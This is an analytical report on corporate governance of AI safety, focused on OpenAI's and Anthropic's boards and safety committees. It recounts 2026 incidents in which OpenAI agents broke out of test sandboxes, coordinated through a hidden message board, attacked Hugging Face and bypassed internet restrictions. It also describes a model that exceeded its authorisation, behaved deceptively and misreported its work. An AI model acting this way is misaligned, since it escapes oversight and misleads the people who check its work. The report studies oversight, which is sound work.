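Most of these interviews took place before companies had built many of their current safety processes. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, and more than 120 mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Papers from 2024 and 2025 still describe unreasonable deadlines, understaffed teams, and leaders who push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. The count covers papers rather than companies, and the reviewers had all written such studies themselves. Many of the papers share the same weaknesses, because 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

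The procedures have improved a good deal. Before 2022, staff often tested for bias only after a scandal or because one person cared. Since 2023, more companies have had regular tests, specialist jobs and written internal policies, and some staff have performance targets that include documentation. Deng and colleagues also describe Vaast's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Awareness and procedures have advanced faster than budgets and authority. This is roughly what the decoupling theory predicts, although a slowly improving company might look the same halfway through.

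Staff as well as leaders can resist responsible AI work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied one technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI processes. The researchers had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that the larger problem was staff who felt the work had nothing to do with them. A board that approved a better checklist there would have addressed the smaller problem. The researchers carried out only five formal interviews, but they also shadowed meetings and watched people at work, which few of the other studies did.

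### Staff at the leading AI developers

There is less evidence from the companies that build the most capable models. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI. Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee described a lax approach to safety that came from a wish not to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one laboratory said it was gaming its safety tests. If so, even a board with a full set of risk metrics would be misinformed.

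These concerns are closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the fairness studies, but they are harder to weigh because Gladstone chose which remarks to publish and named neither the speakers nor their companies. It is also unclear how many of the 200 worked at the laboratories. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told Perrigo that many who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly.

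More recent statements suggest that senior people at these companies are worried too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Because it was a petition and not a survey, it doesn't show what employees who did not sign think.

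Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, went further in September 2026 after a colleague resigned in protest. Speaking for himself, he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If Marks is right, these companies differ from those in the earlier interviews, where leaders often seemed not to see a problem. Executives with general concerns may still not hear about a particular failed test, but their concern makes it less likely that ignorance explains their decisions and more likely that competition does.

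AIWI has invited staff at six leading developers to take an anonymous survey on what stops people raising concerns and how companies evaluate them. It plans to publish a report, which may provide better evidence.

### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

A company can behave irresponsibly even when everyone in it is responsible, which may be one reason companies with so many worried employees do not slow down. A company cannot lose more than everything it owns, so its financial loss is the same whether a launch only bankrupts it or also kills thousands of people. Employees care about the difference, but their concern may not affect the launch, because worried candidates turn down jobs, worried staff leave, and those who remain may each see only a small part of the risk.

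Objectors also face a coordination problem. Suppose ten engineers want a launch postponed, and the company could easily replace one of them but not all ten. An engineer who objects alone loses their job and delays the launch by a few days. All ten may therefore keep quiet, although they would have succeeded together, and this can happen without any executive planning it.

Some employees have a more respectable reason to carry on. They think their company is more careful than its rivals and would do more good by continuing to compete. That may be true of one company, but staff at several competing companies cannot all be right that theirs is more careful than the rest.

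A board could solve the engineers' problem by voting to postpone a launch, but directors would first need a way to learn that ten engineers wanted the delay.

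## OpenAI's safety teams and board since 2023

OpenAI's directors once complained that too little information reached them. In November 2023 they dismissed their chief executive because they no longer trusted what he told them. That dispute, a later lawsuit and several security incidents have made more of OpenAI's internal decisions public than any other AI company's. The public record helps in judging the information and decisions links, but it contains almost no evidence on whether the board has reduced harm.

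### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

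Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Tasha McCauley, another, testified by video in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. She said the directors lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed and could make informed decisions", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

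Some of the disputed information concerned safety reviews. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. An expert on nonprofit governance testified that no board could accept such conduct if it had happened. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that, in another case, GPT-4 went into use in India before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the model was not a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful.

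An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, led the board to dismiss Sam Altman. The two explanations overlap, because directors who doubt what they hear about safety reviews cannot judge whether a product is safe. But the finding does mean that the board was not acting to stop a dangerous model. The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit has not settled what the directors knew either, because his complaint was mainly that the commercial business had overshadowed the charity. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

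The episode is discouraging for the link between board engagement and company decisions. The directors used the greatest power a board has, removing the chief executive, but their decision lasted less than a week. Investors and employees had no vote, but the company could not run without them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. When employees all want the same thing and another employer has offered to hire them together, they can evidently overcome the coordination problem that keeps worried engineers quiet, as they did here to restore Altman.

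### Safety teams that came and went

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The commitment was unusually clear, since AI companies seldom publish a safety budget as a number.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power.

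A promised share of computing power should be an easy figure for directors to follow. Safety itself is hard to measure, but anyone with access to the company's records can count the hours its processors spent on one team's work. Nothing public shows that the board asked for that figure. Even if it had, the 20% would have measured what went into safety research and not whether the research succeeded. (The roughly 20% that OpenAI now spends on monitoring is a different quantity.)

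Campbell testified that she left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after it had disbanded two of its safety teams. The second, AGI Readiness, had worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, gave a milder account, testifying that other teams had taken over some of the research and that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He listed separate groups for safeguards and tests, the company's frontier safety framework, alignment (training models to act on human values), rules on model behaviour, and investigations. These staff numbers only partly address Leike's complaint, which was about computing power and priorities.

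The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded a third team, Preparedness, at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denies disbanding it, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. TNW, which admits that it repeated the story without first asking OpenAI for comment, notes that the two sides agree on much of the substance. Senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one kind of danger, such as biological or cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. TNW worries that no single team now considers all the risks together, though the senior staff all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. This matters to the board because directors who want to know the total risk need someone below them to combine the separate assessments.

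### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's departure. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, after it had spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety procedures. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora and had voted to remove Altman.

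On paper, the committee already receives much of what the proposal for board engagement asks for. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), management briefs it on safety tests for major releases, and it gets regular reports on current and future models, including how they behave after release. It also meets members of the safety teams, and the full board hears about safety periodically. But the announcement does not say how often the reports come or whether directors or managers choose their contents.

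The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on 20 conditions. The agreement with California sets out the committee's power to halt a release. Stokel-Walker points out that the committee can use this power even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. The company must provide, at no charge, the staff and resources the nonprofit needs.

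The chief executive or a delegate still decides whether to release a model, so a launch goes ahead if the directors do nothing, even if nobody has told them about a problem. The rule may be stricter than this, because the agreement also refers to a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. However, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count, so outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's consent.

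Not For Private Gain, a group that thinks the restructuring was a major loss for the public, doubts that the committee can use these powers well. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Until September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may not reflect how he sees oversight.

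In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop training models on human feedback. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. The October 2025 agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and he appears to meet that condition. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government body that tests advanced models, where he has promised to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

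Christiano's appointment should help most with the information link. A director with his background can tell whether a safeguard that stops 91% of attacks is alarming, and can ask how the safety team chose the attacks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He says that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and the leadership take the problem seriously, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

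### Delays at the committee's request

The best evidence that the committee has changed a decision comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026. He said that, besides the two formal requests for a delay, the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript, he said management had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

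This was sworn testimony from someone in a position to know, and it goes against the strongest version of the decoupling theory, in which a committee meets but nothing else changes. It also shows that directors can easily influence a launch if it has to wait while staff answer their questions, because they then don't need to win a vote against management.

The testimony doesn't give enough detail to judge how much the delays mattered. The models and dates are not public, and a delay could have lasted three days or three months. It is also unclear what the safety staff had recommended. If they had already asked for more time, the committee may have given them the authority they lacked, or it may have approved something management was going to do anyway. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused the company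 little disruption. Kolter also had some interest in showing that his committee works.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI had a serious failure while testing how well several models could hack. The models ran as AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks broke out of their sandboxes to look for the answers elsewhere. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

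OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline that shows where the information stopped:

- **12 May.** An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents, in a shared service for installing software.
- **Late May.** An internal team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and also sees forbidden internet access.
- **4–8 July.** Heavy use by the agents crashes the service. Security staff rebuild it, which wipes the message board by accident, and the hacking tests restart. The leaders of this response do not know about the message board or what it means. The agents soon build another one.
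- **11–12 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July without knowing who is behind it.
- **19–21 July.** A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. The company connects them to the attack and makes its part in it public.

OpenAI had the warning about six weeks before it would have been most useful, but it did not reach the managers handling the July outage, so it is unlikely to have reached the board. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the test as early as 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. Directors would not have learned any of this from a quarterly slide of model test scores.

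OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A report on the share of all training and testing under monitoring would have shown directors this gap. They could have understood it without knowing about hacking, and could have asked management to close it.

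OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. What the committee knew beforehand is not public. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced the two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Altman wrote on X that "we have paused some frontier RL training" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*, 2026), and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters. Neither said which person or body had made the decision.

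OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company whose nonprofit owns a stake of about a quarter, worth close to $200 billion. The lost research time presumably cost far more.

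The simplest explanation for the pause is that OpenAI followed its own framework. It could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required slower development until the right safeguards were ready. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had meant to update the framework with suitable safeguards before any model became Critical, but had not done so. The framework therefore required the company to slow down but did not specify what would be enough to speed up again. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

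The rule also depends on which models OpenAI judges to be Critical, and it made that judgement under heavy pressure. In late July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that the company had a lot to explain if the Hugging Face attack did not count as Critical. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that attack, but its announcement gives the attack as one of two reasons for the change.

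Politicians and staff were also pressing for action. House members wrote to Altman on 10 August about possible negligence (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026). The government already had some influence over OpenAI's launches. In June, the company had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request (SiliconANGLE, *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO*, 2026).

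Several senior alignment researchers and the head of ethics had left OpenAI, according to an Axios report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Toner, the former director, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought that the effort looked genuine, but that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

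### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's new internet restrictions. It was supposed to identify the writer of a blog post by searching only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up website addresses could still reach the public internet. It used this route to contact an outside chatbot, confirmed the connection by asking about the capital of France, and then sent 18 more questions.

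The August pause produced a sensible rule giving staff 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alarm or stop the activity, but a month later OpenAI could not yet follow it reliably. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as intended, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

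OpenAI then stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with software tools. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company's statement attributes the decision to "we" and names no executive or director. OpenAI published no estimate of the cost, but it abandoned the model involved and so lost whatever it had spent on training it. It resumed training without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents OpenAI used to attack the remaining connections found weaknesses in almost every service. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

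OpenAI says it paused training because its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had wrongly assumed no live internet access. This is a good reason to stop, and it fits the details, but the timing suggests another motive as well. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer.

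Pressure from the White House is a less likely cause, because President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Lawmakers and technical experts wanted a slowdown, though, and Altman had publicly called for one.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with the training pause still in force, OpenAI shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had exceeded its authorisation, had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, and had sometimes misreported what it had done.

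The coverage does not identify who decided to delay the model. Concerns from OpenAI's own researchers led to the delay, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The researchers' influence is therefore better documented here than in either pause. Their success also contrasts with most of the interview studies, in which reviewers became involved late and had to prove that a product was harmful.

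Two other factors may have helped the researchers win. First, AI executives were due to meet Trump the following day, and companies faced new pressure to answer for misuse of their models. Second, an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and customers who let it act in their email or code would have noticed quickly. OpenAI missed its October launch and gave no figure for the cost of the delay, but releasing the model might also have reduced sales. A model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people would be a harder test.

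### How much credit the board deserves

The board deserves credit for the two formal delays and an unknown number of shorter ones if management would not have waited anyway. No public evidence connects a director to the August pause, the September pause or the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI did not mention the committee in either of its long August posts about the pause and the attack. This is only weak evidence that the directors did nothing, because boards usually apply pressure in private and OpenAI rarely says in its posts who decided anything. But OpenAI was facing questions from Congress about its oversight that summer, so it had good reason to mention the committee if the committee had ordered a pause.

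The order of events also suggests other causes for the pauses. The committee had existed for more than two years by August 2026, and according to Forlini the company had never before paused AI development over safety. The first pause came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and the second within days of another breach. Christiano joined between the two pauses, but that is far too little evidence to show that his presence made a difference.

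The directors may have had an indirect influence through the framework. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would approve a single framework for launch decisions. If the committee approved the April 2025 version, directors helped set the rule that required the company to slow down in August 2026. They would have settled the question 16 months earlier, when no particular launch was at stake and it was easy to agree. Such a rule resembles the fixed rule that is optimal in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it does not depend on directors noticing a bad number in time.

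It's even harder to credit the board with any reduction in harm. The September breach, in which an agent asked a chatbot questions, was much less serious than the July one because it did not compromise another company's servers. This may reflect the stronger safeguards, but two incidents with different models and tasks are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI might also have caught the second one early partly by luck.

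### Outside assessors

Much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. But the Office of Senator Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, says OpenAI set the terms and supplied data from only one week. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

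OpenAI has since given outsiders a more permanent role. In November 2026 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, an evaluator, had reported an attempt by apparent OpenAI agents to hack a Department of Education website. Goodfire studies how models work internally. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

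These assessors could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests that overseers need evidence that the project's own managers have not already interpreted, and part-time directors can't produce it themselves. The assessors would help the committee most if its members could choose some of the questions and read the answers before OpenAI redacts them.

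## Boards and safety at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's rivals organise safety differently. At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses most of the directors. Google relies on councils of managers, and at Meta and xAI one person controls the shareholders' votes. The same three questions apply to each company: does the board get safety information, can it stop a release, and is it publicly known to have stopped one?

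Anthropic has disclosed far more than the other three companies. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus, which tells investors what a company does, who controls it and what risks it faces. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to much larger companies, Alphabet and SpaceX, whose filings also cover advertising and rockets.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). As a public benefit corporation, it may weigh that purpose against profit. But this legal form does not make directors answerable to the public, and Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the Trust for that reason.

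The Trust is designed to have five trustees, and Stokel-Walker reports that they can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Their power grew in stages; in 2023 they chose one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, credits it with appointing Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

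Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the founders control the outcome through a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote all public shareholders combined. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

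The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or postpone a launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can act only by choosing directors. To stop a dangerous model, they would have to learn of the danger and replace directors who refused to act, and the new directors would then have to overrule management. That would probably take too long to stop a launch a week away, although directors who know the Trust can remove them may act sooner.

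Anthropic's structure addresses only part of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2023, when investors and staff together reversed the board's decision. Anthropic's investors now have little say, but its staff could still leave for a competitor. Employees also have formal influence, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they and the founders can together overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

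The trustees' main advantage is that they have no money at stake. Amodei, by contrast, holds about 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offering price that the Associated Press reported. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal financial motive but not their wish to see the company succeed. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first ones.

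### What reaches Anthropic's directors

Directors at Anthropic receive safety documents on a more definite schedule than OpenAI's published rules provide. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, they get:

- **A Risk Report every three to six months.** It covers all released models and some internal ones, and describes the dangers, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Directors also receive the criticisms that staff made of the draft.
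- **A quarterly update on possible breaches of the policy.** Staff can report breaches anonymously. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, management must tell the board promptly.
- **The company's safety goals.** Anthropic also reports whether it has met them.

At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. This helps prevent a manager from suppressing bad news about their own work. The Trust gets regular briefings, and a change in April 2026 let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

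These rules come close to making safety a standing agenda item, although they only require management to send documents and don't require the board to discuss them. The larger weakness is timing, because management sends directors the Risk Report only after approving it. Anthropic also does not produce a Risk Report for every model. If the invented company followed this policy, its directors might not see the 91% figure until after the chief executive had decided to launch in March.

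Reporting every six months becomes less adequate as AI development speeds up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes an 11-week study by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the models change as much between reports as they previously did in a year. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

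KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, so he knows an industry that must test its products for safety before selling them. Liddell worked in the first Trump White House. Neither is an AI researcher, and they would need help to judge whether a particular test result is alarming. The committee includes no Anthropic executives, whereas the company's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the full board and sits on its nominating committee.

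### METR's review of the Risk Report

Directors can act on a Risk Report only if it is accurate. In October 2026 METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the review as questioning Anthropic's method but affirming its conclusion.

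METR's reasons for agreeing matter more to a board than the agreement. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That main reason will stop applying as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

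This is a problem for anyone who wants to give directors a single number or rating. A "low" rating could mean that the safeguards work or that the model is still too weak to need them, and a board should feel comfortable approving a much stronger model only in the first case. A useful report would assess the model's capabilities and its safeguards separately, much as Campos and colleagues separate the risk indicator from the control indicator.

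METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Directors receive the underlying report, so they may have known this already. In a further review in November, METR found that the August Risk Report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, so even directors who read all of it would have had too reassuring a picture.

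The policy partly remedies this by requiring an outside reviewer to examine any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers "highly capable" models, which include models that can dramatically speed up AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar, but in its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outside review of such reports therefore seems close to being compulsory, if it is not already.

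### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Trust. They need explicit approval from both bodies beforehand only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what the company calls marginal risk.

If a model could help terrorists but a competitor already sells one that would help them almost as much, Anthropic might argue that its own launch adds little danger. Every developer can make this argument about every other, so an industry could become very dangerous through small steps that each look harmless. It makes sense to send that decision to people outside management. But the rule giving the board a vote applies only if the argument plays "a major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer judges how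 to interpret the policy, so a manager can influence whether the board votes at all.

Directors have the usual legal power to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so they could stop any release they knew about. But no rule requires their approval for an ordinary launch. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus to defer to the board on a dangerous model. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company acknowledges in the prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough and may get them wrong.

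In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public, because the model could find unknown flaws in essentially all important software. It gave cybersecurity firms access so that they could repair the flaws first, as Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes. Amodei later listed the delay among the choices that had cost the company money. This is good evidence that safety can outweigh sales at Anthropic, but no known statement credits the directors or the Trust with the decision. The harm from a release would also have been immediate and easy to trace to the company, so the decision, like the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, was not the hardest test of whether safety comes before sales.

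The clearest decision involving Anthropic's board loosened the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The new version replaced this commitment with goals for the company and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Changes to the policy need the board's approval in consultation with the Trust, so the directors presumably approved this one.

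They may have been right. A promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But the change matters to the proposal for board engagement, because informed directors who take safety seriously can still conclude that competition leaves them little choice, and more information would not have changed that in this case.

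### What safety costs, and the pressure to cut it

Anthropic warns investors that its mission may lose them money. According to NDTV Profit, the company says it might delay or abandon opportunities, even where this hurts shareholders in the near term. The Straits Times quotes another warning that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

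Such warnings help directors who want to postpone a launch, since shareholders cannot easily complain about delays they accepted when they bought their shares. But the warnings do not show that directors will postpone one, because companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

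Actual spending would be better evidence, but the draft prospectus gave no figure. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the prospectus described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and as competing with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. One week may not be typical, and the figure probably understates the effort because some safety work needs people more than processors. It is not comparable with the 20% that OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team, because the two percentages have different bases.

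The accounts also leave out the risk that cannot be insured. International Business Times Australia cites a Wall Street Journal report that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for Anthropic to insure against. An insurer would normally charge a careless company more, which gives managers a reason to be careful before any accident happens. When no insurer covers the risk, directors have to hold managers to that standard themselves.

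In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. He said Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year and that its safety work made this harder. He had said earlier that the company would lose and stop existing if it stayed on the sidelines.

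Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in the same month. In a public letter to colleagues, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society. He mentioned pressure to set aside what matters most but did not accuse the company of a particular unsafe launch. His letter is therefore weak evidence about any one decision, but it fits Amodei's account. Both men described strong pressure, although a chief executive and a departing safety researcher have opposite reasons to distort the truth.

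If a company's survival is at stake, it has to weigh safety metrics against the fear of bankruptcy, not only against a missed sales target. The financial pressure on Anthropic has eased since then. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a delay of a few months would no longer threaten its existence. It also had to pay large computing bills whether or not it launched on time.

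### METR's staff inside Anthropic

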